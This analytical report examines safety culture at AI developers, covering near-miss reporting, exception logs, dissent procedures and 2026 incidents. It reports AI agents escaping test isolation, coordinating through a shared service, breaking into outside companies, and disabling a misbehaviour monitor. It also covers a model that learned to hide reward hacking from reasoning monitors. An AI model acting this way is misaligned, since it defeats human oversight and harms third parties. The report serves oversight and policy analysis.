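Counts of model behaviour are also weak evidence of whether staff feel able to speak up. An engineer might start a test with the wrong network permissions and correct them ten minutes later, or a reviewer might realize that the evaluators tested the wrong version of a model. Perhaps only one or two people know about such a mistake, so whether anyone else learns of it depends on trust, much as it did in Edmondson's hospital units. Reports of these human close calls are probably more informative about safety culture than tens of thousands of model episodes, but no AI developer appears to publish them.

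### Proposals for sharing near misses

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of confidential reporting when discussing how to report AI incidents. By late 2026 there were several proposals for sharing AI near misses, but no system with protections like ASRS's appears to have been running among developers.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Hoefer explains that a near miss falls short of a control incident but creates a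 foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance includes channels for developers to share both kinds of event with the agencies. In early November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

Hoefer notes that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer, because it may show what failed and when the company knew. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research organization, proposes trial "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early, candid reporting. It also recommends that governments require near-miss reports, extend reporting to training and internal use, and ensure that lessons reach the whole industry. Mandatory reporting could fill gaps in the record, but a developer still has to notice a near miss and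 classify it as one.

At a meeting hosted by Finland and Norway on October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary international pilot to collect reports of AI failures and near misses from governments, businesses and other users, who may see problems that developers do not. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that the hosts said expert talks would follow but gave no timetable, and that their statement did not say the pilot would go ahead.

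In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the groups that receive reports rarely share them with others who need them. They built an open-source tool that can send one standardized report to several developers and coordinators at once. The tool is for flaws in AI systems already in use, so it would not capture a close call during training.

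Two features of ASRS would be hard to copy in AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are so many pilots, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, so a detailed account of an event might identify the company even without its name. ASRS also accepts reports directly from individuals, whereas the American guidance on AI is mainly for organizations. If a manager at an AI developer decides that a close call is not worth reporting, the engineer who saw it needs another place to report it. Whistleblower channels are a poor substitute, because someone who wants to describe an honest mistake may not want to accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

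## Deviation logs, exception requests and noncompliance reports

In an exception request, someone asks for permission to depart from a safety rule and states which rule, why and for how long. This creates a record earlier than a near-miss report, which is written after something has almost gone wrong. A deviation log lists the exceptions that managers granted and any departures discovered afterwards. A noncompliance report is a statement, usually from an employee, that the organization has broken one of its own rules. If Vaughan was right that departures become normal through a series of approvals, these records should show that process.

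### How hazardous industries keep these records

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to review most changes to equipment or procedures before making them. Engineers call this management of change. The review covers the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorize it. Replacing a part with an identical one needs no review.

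A permit to bypass an alarm works on a shorter timescale. Suppose the level alarm on a tank keeps sounding falsely, and operators want to silence it until a technician can fix it. Their supervisor writes down the reason and a substitute protection, such as a worker who reads the gauge every 15 minutes, so that the tank is still monitored. Someone outside production approves the bypass for only 12 hours, so that it doesn't continue indefinitely. An extension needs a more senior signature, and the technician tests the alarm before it goes back into service.

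When a plant defers maintenance, an engineer assesses how long the repair can safely wait and sets a new date. A waiver lets an organization keep using equipment that does not meet a requirement, sometimes for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 shuttle components in the most critical category, where failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36 percent of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

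### What to measure

Five measures follow from such a log:

- **Number open:** how many exceptions are in force on a given day.
- **Age:** how long each open exception has lasted.
- **Repeat extensions:** how many exceptions managers have renewed more than once.
- **Share approved after the fact:** how often staff departed from the rule first and got permission later.
- **Share refused:** how often the approver said no.

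The number open depends on both how many exceptions managers grant and how long they last. When both are steady:

number open = exceptions granted per week × average duration in weeks

A developer that grants 10 exceptions a week, lasting two weeks on average, will have about 20 open at any time. If the average duration rises to six weeks, it will have about 60 open, even though staff are requesting exceptions no more often. A busy period could also raise the number, but longer durations are more worrying because they mean that temporary arrangements are becoming permanent.

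The share of requests refused is harder to interpret. A fall from 20 percent to 2 percent could mean that staff have learned which requests are reasonable, or that the approver now signs everything. Someone has to read a sample of the requests to find out which. A very high share can also do harm if staff conclude that asking is pointless and go ahead without permission.

### Why an empty log is suspicious

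If Rasmussen was right that hardly anyone follows instructions exactly, an empty log probably means that people are not using it. If a team averages six requests a quarter and they arrive independently, it would log none by chance in only about 1 quarter in 400.

Auditors can check the log against other records, as CCPS has them do for plant changes. If configuration records show that a safeguard was off 40 times, and only 10 of those times appear in the log, the log captures a quarter of what it should. This check is easier at an AI developer than at a refinery because so much of the developer's work leaves a trace in software.

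Outsiders should be equally wary of a clean public record. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google was one of the few AI developers without a disclosed security lapse until September 2026, when it became public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing.

### What AI developers provide for

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The version in force in May 2025 committed the company to a process that let staff anonymously report possible noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. It also required the officer to update the board regularly on serious cases and overall trends.

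AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, analysed Anthropic's published procedure. Staff report through NAVEX, an outside platform that allows anonymity, and the channel also seems open to research partners and outside evaluators. AIWI stresses that the channel covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. An engineer who sees a dangerous shortcut that the RSP doesn't prohibit would need a different route. The two others Anthropic lists are an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety concerns.

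The company revised the procedure internally in February 2026 and published the new version in March. According to Anthropic (2026), the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Counting those informal questions could be useful, since people may ask one long before making a formal accusation.

Anthropic disclosed its first lapses in October 2024, after reviewing a year under the original policy:

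- It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy for autonomous abilities without first updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- In one area, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

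Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the first by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes evaluations worse, and to the second by removing the ambiguity. For the fourth, it amended the policy to note that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. Changing the rule was therefore at least part of the remedy in three of the four cases. Each change may have been sensible, but a deviation log should distinguish between restoring a safeguard and changing the requirement. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many noncompliance reports it has received since then, or how many it upheld.

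METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found accountability provisions in all 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, but the provisions differ widely. Among the versions METR listed, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to Anthropic's approach. OpenAI employees can report suspected violations under a separate company policy on raising concerns, and the company promises to track and investigate them.

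Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has internal councils review the company's response when a model reaches a danger threshold. Meta's Frontier AI Framework has a leadership team decide whether to proceed with a model. These provisions don't give engineers a place to report that the company has skipped a step, though either company may have such a channel outside its framework. xAI's Risk Management Framework refers to protections for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety, but few skipped tests would qualify as such a threat.

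### Eleven months without a filter

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the largest disclosed deviation, which appeared in a risk report that Anthropic published on August 14, 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

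The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the filters from blocking answers. It also turned off logging, so staff had no record of suspicious exchanges to review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors' screening was too weak to stop even the less capable of the attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February 2026 risk report. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

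Anthropic used an AI model to check every message people sent during the period for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen ones from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

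The filters had never worked on these platforms, so this was not a case of a working safeguard deteriorating. Nobody had requested an exception, so an exception log would not have revealed the problem, but sending a few prohibited questions through each platform in May 2025 would probably have exposed it within a day. To find such cases, a developer needs software that regularly checks whether every intended safeguard is running. The Next Web's account does not explain how Anthropic discovered the gap. Finding it through a routine check would reflect better on the company's safety culture than finding it by chance. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

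An outsider discovered another failure on the same platforms, which Anthropic's own monitoring had not flagged. After a tip in April 2026, the company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been exploitable for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

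### A penalty in the wrong place

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting high scores by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. One way to catch it is to read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. If training penalizes the model for mentioning shortcuts there, it may learn to stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

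Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If 100 shortcuts became 126, a monitor that relied on the reasoning could have caught about 89 at first and about 80 at the end, so its count would have fallen even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

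A mistake in one team's training setup weakened a safeguard that another team might rely on. The mistake occurred in a small run that was not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. The passage Cheng quotes doesn't include when someone noticed the error or how long it had lasted, and a useful log entry would need both.

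Anthropic had disclosed a similar error two months earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that models' reasoning had leaked into the calculation of rewards in at least 2.7 percent of training episodes. A shared record of such errors could help other companies avoid them.

### Models that staff use without safeguards

On October 2, *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported a broader claim by GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning. At a briefing three days earlier, Chan said that models inside AI companies often run without the safeguards on public versions and may not have gone through much safety testing. Chan named no specific case, so the claim does not show how common this is or how long it lasts.

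OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to its July 2026 breach. Anthropic said three of its models hacked outside companies during cybersecurity tests run without the usual filters and monitoring. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic disclosed them only in July, after the events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests.

Evaluators can have good reason to turn safeguards off. They will learn little about how well a model can attack computer systems if a filter blocks every attempt. As with the permit to bypass an alarm, turning off the safeguard is acceptable only if the substitute protection works. Here the substitute was isolation from the internet, and it failed. An exception log should therefore record what replaces the missing safeguard, who tested the replacement and when normal protection returns.

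Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The need for these controls gives Chan's claim some support, at least at Anthropic.

### Does publishing punish candour?

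The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards, so Anthropic may look worse than its rivals only because it is more open. Disclosure also invites further demands. The office of US Representative Casar released a follow-up letter about the hacking incidents, listing questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anybody had warned the company beforehand.

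Admitting a deviation could also mean admitting a legal violation, because California's SB 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Managers who expect every entry to appear in the press or in court may ask staff to write less down, which would make the log less useful to the people inside the company who need it most.

Some readers do think better of a developer for disclosing its mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found several of the disclosures alarming, but his opinion of Anthropic improved moderately because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about them. His improved opinion was conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst.

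Outsiders can't check that condition. Anthropic had one of its own models review a draft of the report against internal documents, and published the criticisms. One was that the company had completely redacted one of the incidents that revealed the most about its models' behaviour. An independent trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of these reports, but had not done so.

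The case for publishing is stronger for totals than for full entries. Outsiders can track totals over time to see whether exceptions are accumulating, without learning anyone's name or the details of a security hole. An honest company also has the most to lose when it discloses alone, so requiring every large developer to publish the same types of figures would reduce that risk. Full entries could go to an auditor to check the totals.

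### A summary that a developer could publish

The table below shows what such a summary might contain, with invented numbers.

| Item | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exceptions requested | 40 | 60 |
| Requests refused | 8 | 3 |
| Exceptions approved after the fact | 2 | 12 |
| Exceptions open at the end of the quarter | 10 | 30 |
| Median age of open exceptions | 15 days | 50 days |
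| Open exceptions renewed more than once | 1 | 9 |
| Unapproved deviations discovered | 12 | 9 |
| Unapproved deviations that outsiders discovered | 1 | 4 |
| Median time from start to discovery | 6 days | 40 days |
| Deviations resolved by changing the rule | 1 | 5 |
| Noncompliance reports from staff | 6 | 2 |
| Noncompliance reports upheld | 2 | 1 |

The table suggests that the company is getting worse at finding its own problems, even though it could truthfully announce that unapproved deviations had fallen by a quarter and that staff had reported fewer violations. Deviations last longer before anyone notices, and outsiders find more of them. The approver refuses 5 percent of requests, down from 20 percent, and staff increasingly request exceptions after they have already acted.

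The developer could group entries by type of safeguard, such as filters, monitoring, access controls and evaluations, without naming the system. It could hold back a deviation until it had fixed the weakness, then add it to the figures for the quarter when the deviation began. As with near misses, it should also publish how much work the figures cover, such as the number of evaluations and internal deployments.

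Anthropic has said it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. It could do the same for its own departures from procedure. An outside auditor would check a random sample of configuration changes against the log each quarter and publish the share that had no matching entry.

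## The signals before OpenAI's July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The events leading up to this breach are better documented than those before any other AI incident. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for much of what its AI agents did beforehand and how its staff responded. Journalists later reported what employees had told executives months earlier.

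OpenAI wrote the report about its own conduct, although outside advisers checked key findings. An independent review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, covered only July 7 to 13, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the decisions relevant to this section came before that week.

### Nine weeks of signals

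| Date | What happened | What staff did | Days from the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent tried to get around its internet block and failed | No response in OpenAI's account | 64 before |
| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this | The information did not reach the leaders who needed it | 46 before |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 14 before |
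| July 5 | A shared internal service had failed, and responders found signs of a takeover | OpenAI shut the service down that day, then rebuilt it | 6 before |
| July 7 | The rebuilt service was running | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | 4 before |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | No response in OpenAI's account | 3 before |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know | 0 |
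| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | 5 after |
| July 19 | A security tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the evaluation that day | 8 after |

OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in on July 20, told Hugging Face, and made its involvement public the next day.

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, says that some of the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post for general readers that OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have" and lists weak escalation of early warning signs among the causes.

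### What staff saw in May

On May 8, the agent tried to get past a block on files its task depended on, and failed. One failed attempt gave nobody much reason to expect a break-in two months later, so the failure to foresee it is best explained by ordinary uncertainty. OpenAI's investigators also found a trace of unusual activity from April 20, which would probably have been even weaker evidence at the time.

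By May 26 the block had failed, and an internal team had seen agents using the internet when they should have had no access. The team had also seen an agent exchanging messages through the shared service. According to OpenAI, the message exchange and its significance were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July, 40 days later, even though responders had come across the messages again on June 27. This looks like a failure to pass information to the right people, and it fits Turner's observation that warnings get lost when too many people each hold a piece.

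This explanation also suits OpenAI's leaders, because it implies they would have acted if they had known. An investigator could test it by finding out what the team wrote down in May, whom it told and whether anyone replied. If the team kept quiet because it expected no response, the problem was the safety culture as well as how information was passed on.

### The June 27 alert

The June alert is harder to judge. In a cybersecurity evaluation, a model is supposed to hack something, so a tool that detects hacking will sometimes go off when the test is working as planned. On-call staff who had cleared many such alerts might reasonably clear another. But OpenAI had intended the evaluation to run in isolation, which was the main protection left with other safeguards turned off for the test. Responders had found agents using a shared service to move through the network.

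*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the technical report for omitting employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the staff thought the isolation was intact, lacked the authority to stop the run, or worried about a delay.

The most likely explanation may be a missing rule, as with the Deepwater Horizon's pressure test, which had no pass criteria. OpenAI has since decided to define which model behaviours require escalation, which suggests that its on-call staff had no clear threshold in June.

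### Repair and restart

OpenAI quickly took the service offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing within two days, and by the early hours of July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet.

Like NASA after the foam loss of 1983, OpenAI repaired the damage without addressing the cause, which here was the behaviour of the agents that had taken over the service. The restart seems to have resulted mainly from the routing failure in May and June. The responders did not know that agents with separate tasks were working together, so they saw a software flaw that could be fixed in software. Schedule pressure could also explain the two-day turnaround, but OpenAI's stated basis for restarting was that the fixes were in place.

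The July restart also weakens the claim that stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented the breach. A pause just long enough to patch the service would probably have failed in the same way. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to ask why the agents were communicating at all.

### Two employees' emails

The clearest sign of a cultural problem came months before the breach. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of a September 29 New York Times article, describes emails in which two employees told top executives they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response to their warnings.

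The warning reached people with the power to act, and they answered by citing the schedule, so poor routing can't explain this. The warning was also more specific than Ed Pierson's at Boeing, because it named a safeguard whose absence mattered. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on the evaluations in the incident. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

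One reason for caution is that executives at a large company receive many warnings, and there is no public count of those that came to nothing. Another is that the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a release date can't have been the direct reason for rushing it. However, a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and a habit of hurrying tests could affect both models.

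杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), published by the Chinese news site DoNews, summarizes OpenAI's reply to the Times. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has dedicated channels for raising them and acts promptly when outside researchers report vulnerabilities. He added that OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. The outside researchers, however, told the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their findings.

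Other staff accounts also describe competitive pressure. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarizes a July press report based on more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, who described increasingly aggressive training methods in a race with Anthropic for the best cybersecurity abilities. Some said that after earlier tests showed models could escape, OpenAI received warnings that its approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. This is close to what happened, but the sources spoke afterward and may remember the warnings as clearer than they were.

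AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with rivals. The concerns were mostly about outsiders, including foreign governments, obtaining OpenAI's secrets. These accounts support the claim that OpenAI put speed ahead of security, but the staff did not predict that a model would break out. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme identifying risks and responding decisively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports,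 complained more broadly about the company's culture when he resigned.

### Rules that would have caught it

Several practices from chemical plants and refineries would have given warning before July 11. The table restates them as rules for an AI developer. The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody has tested these rules against OpenAI's records.

| Rule | Industrial model | First alarm | Days before the intrusion | Alarms without later harm |
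|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Count every blocked attempt to leave a test environment | Tier 3 challenges to safety systems | May 8 | 64 | Very many |
| Report every unauthorized internet connection to a senior manager | Tolerance of zero for a failed control | May 26 | 46 | Some |
| Stop any run with safeguards off if its isolation fails | Conditions on a permit to bypass an alarm | June 27 | 14 | Some |
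| Have someone outside the testing team approve a restart after a takeover | Management of change | July 7 | 4 | Few |

The senior-manager rule best combines early warning with a manageable number of alarms. It would also have dealt with the routing problem, because the team that saw the unauthorized connections in May would not have had to decide whether they were important enough to pass on. But the rule depends on someone recognizing and reporting the connection, which is a reason to have software send the report.

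The permit rule might have been the most useful on June 27. Once responders found agents moving through the network, the permit to test without the usual safeguards would have lapsed, and someone more senior would have had to sign off on continuing the run.

A staff survey could have picked up doubts about management's priorities, which the two employees evidently had, but it would not have led anyone to the shared service. Tracking overdue corrective actions might not have helped either, because OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about within days.

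### How many false alarms?

No public record shows how often OpenAI's staff saw alerts like the one on June 27 and let the run continue without harm. Investigators reviewed these weeks because they ended in a breach, so Perrow's sampling problem applies here too. If staff had already cleared 200 similar alerts that year, the June alert would have looked unremarkable, but that many clearances could also mean that clearing alerts had become a habit.

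Stricter rules could take up staff time and delay testing. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents make 1,000 blocked attempts to leave their test environments every quarter. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, about one full-time job. Stopping a run each time would be far more disruptive, so it makes sense to count these attempts and investigate any increase. Suppose also that isolation fails 20 times a quarter, and that only one of those failures would ever lead to harm outside the company. A developer that stops the affected run for a day each time would lose 20 days of testing, spread over many runs, and 19 of the stops would seem unnecessary.

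It would be misleading to call those 19 stops false alarms because, as with the shuttle's foam, a safeguard has failed whether or not anyone gets hurt. Real failures were also not especially rare in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. 杨 reports more than ten incidents in which OpenAI's systems acted without instruction, including attempts to break into organizations.

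### OpenAI's new rules for responding

OpenAI's plan adds a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing incident-response plan. The main changes are these:

- Specified behaviours, such as trying to get past a boundary or coordinating with agents on other runs, trigger escalation according to their severity.
- The plan names the safety, security and other teams that must take part in a response.
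- It sets out who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.
- Monitoring software alerts researchers and security engineers when it detects dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

In June the evaluation continued because nobody had established a need to stop it. The 30-minute rule reverses that burden of proof by requiring someone to show that it is safe to continue.

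The events of July 19 suggest how much difference this could make. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Agents were reading stored OpenAI secrets by 14:43. A pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before that, if staff had classed the alert as severe. At first, however, they saw no connection with the Hugging Face break-in.

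The rule could also provide a good indicator: the share of severe alerts that responders cleared or acted on within 30 minutes. Staff could raise that share by labelling awkward alerts as less severe, so an auditor would need to recheck a sample of the lower-rated ones.

These changes address poor routing and uncertainty better than they address the emails. The procedure covers employees who notice a model misbehaving, but the two employees had complained that monitoring was inadequate before there was a specific incident to report. A developer could treat such a complaint as an open safety finding, with a deadline and a written reply from someone who is not responsible for the release date.

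OpenAI has also committed staff to security. According to AsiaOne, Thibault Sottiaux, an executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August and later took charge of securing its internal systems. His influence may speed up the repairs. But he is now responsible for both products and a major security project, and in all three accident inquiries, concerns had gone to managers who were also responsible for the schedule.

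### Were later responses faster?

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it responded to the breach on a large scale. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model most responsible, and it later paused some training of models meant for release. But how a company behaves after a public embarrassment is weak evidence of how it will treat the next ambiguous alert.

In October, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported another failure. A 30-minute limit starts when responders get an alert, so it offers no protection if agents can switch off the system that sends alerts. A developer would also need an independent check that the monitor is running and an alarm that goes off when the monitor stops reporting.

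Anthropic took until late September to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. There is not yet good evidence that AI developers became faster at responding during 2026. To provide it, they would have to publish when the behaviour in each incident began, when someone first noticed it and when staff stopped it. At OpenAI, the alert that led staff to stop the evaluation came eight days after the Hugging Face intrusion began, but 54 days after the internal team's observations in May.

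## Safety objections overruled before a launch

The two OpenAI employees emailed executives their warning about monitoring, and the public learned of it only because a newspaper found out. An organization can instead give staff a formal way to object, and record each objection, the answer and who gave it. An auditor can then look for patterns in the records.

### When overruling is a warning sign

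A single overruled objection is weak evidence that a developer's safety culture is eroding, because with enough reviewers, someone will usually want to wait. Suppose that 20 specialists review each model, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of objecting to a model that is safe enough to release. About 64 percent of safe models would draw at least one objection. A developer that let any objection block a launch would hold back most of its safe models, and its specialists might start keeping their doubts to themselves.

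Some patterns would be more worrying:

- The person who answers the objection is also responsible for the launch date, as at NASA and Boeing.
- There are no written reasons, so nobody can check later whether the decision-maker understood the objection.
- Managers overrule the same concern at launch after launch without new evidence.
- Nobody objects at all. With the 20 specialists above, one silent launch would be unremarkable, but five in a row would happen by chance only about once in 170 times.

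### Formal dissent at the US nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has two procedures for dissent. Staff can refuse to concur with a draft decision, or file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already taken. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator. The NRC agreed to the owner's requests to extend this to 21 days and then to 62, and staff filed formal dissents. When staff file such a dissent, a panel studies the issue and reports to a senior manager.

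Under an NRC directive (2020), objections to a draft decision are decided by the executive one level above the person who signs it. The signer therefore can't dismiss an objection alone, although the executive may want the same outcome as the signer.

Staff rarely use either procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions in about ten years, during which it made hundreds or thousands of decisions annually. It had ruled on 24 of the 28, and an employee had withdrawn one. It did not report how many of those rulings favored the dissenter, the figure an outsider would most want.

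In a staff survey, 15 percent were unwilling to use the procedure, 18 percent thought it could hurt their careers and 46 percent were unsure. The people who had used it were more positive. Of the 12 who still worked at the agency, nine answered a separate survey. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the procedure had added value to the final decision. This second survey left out anyone who had resigned, and they may have had the worst experiences.

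*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes a less favorable internal study from January 2018. It reports that in 2015 only 68 percent of NRC staff felt they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and a fifth had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. All respondents to a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions reported negative consequences, but Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the agency, acknowledged that there could have been only one respondent. The NRC told Utility Dive that the study was part of its effort to build trust and had found room for improvement.

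The NRC also reviewed both procedures that year. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 complaints and suggested why people who filed dissents and the managers who decided them disagreed about reform. The filers mostly doubted that the process led to good decisions, while the managers mostly thought it took too much work. The agency's tracking system had data to confirm the complaints about delay, but not the others. As with near-miss reports, the count can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so Harrison did not treat it as a measure of whether the procedures work.

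In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out to speed up greatly the two procedures its staff use to dissent, objections to drafts and differing professional opinions. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that staff use them about ten times a year or less. Objections to drafts had taken 59 business days, and the target is now 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, though the agency had not always met the old target. Two trials with objections to drafts took an average of 7.5 days, but two cases are too few to judge whether the faster process produces good decisions.

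An AI developer would need a timetable close to the NRC's new one, because 135 business days is more than six months and a model could be on sale long before the answer came. To save time, the NRC now also checks whether it has already addressed an issue and, if so, spends no new resources on it. A developer that did the same should still log every repeat, because a recurring concern may be the most useful entry in the record.

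### NASA's separate line of authority

After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA now separates technical authority from programme authority, which covers cost and schedule. A programme manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement needs the agreement of someone outside the programme's chain of command.

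Safety officials do not need a final veto. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, the official who had resigned from the shuttle programme a decade earlier, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if debris damaged the shuttle. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they accepted his argument about the crew. Discovery landed safely in July. That doesn't prove Griffin right, but he had answered the objection on its merits and taken public responsibility for the decision.

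According to Harrison, who draws on a 2013 comparison of several organizations, NASA measured its dissent procedures only through questions in staff surveys. The same comparison includes a rule that AI developers could easily adopt. At the drug-review centre of the US Food and Drug Administration, a manager who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why.

### Who can stop a release

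The rules are clearest at OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair.

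The board can reverse a chief executive's decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, explains that the board's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures up to halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, without pushback, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on other occasions. These appear to be the only figures on contested releases made public by any of the four developers discussed here, and they came out in a lawsuit. The campaign welcomed the figures but found no public evidence that the committee, which is made up of part-time board members, has its own staff for this work.

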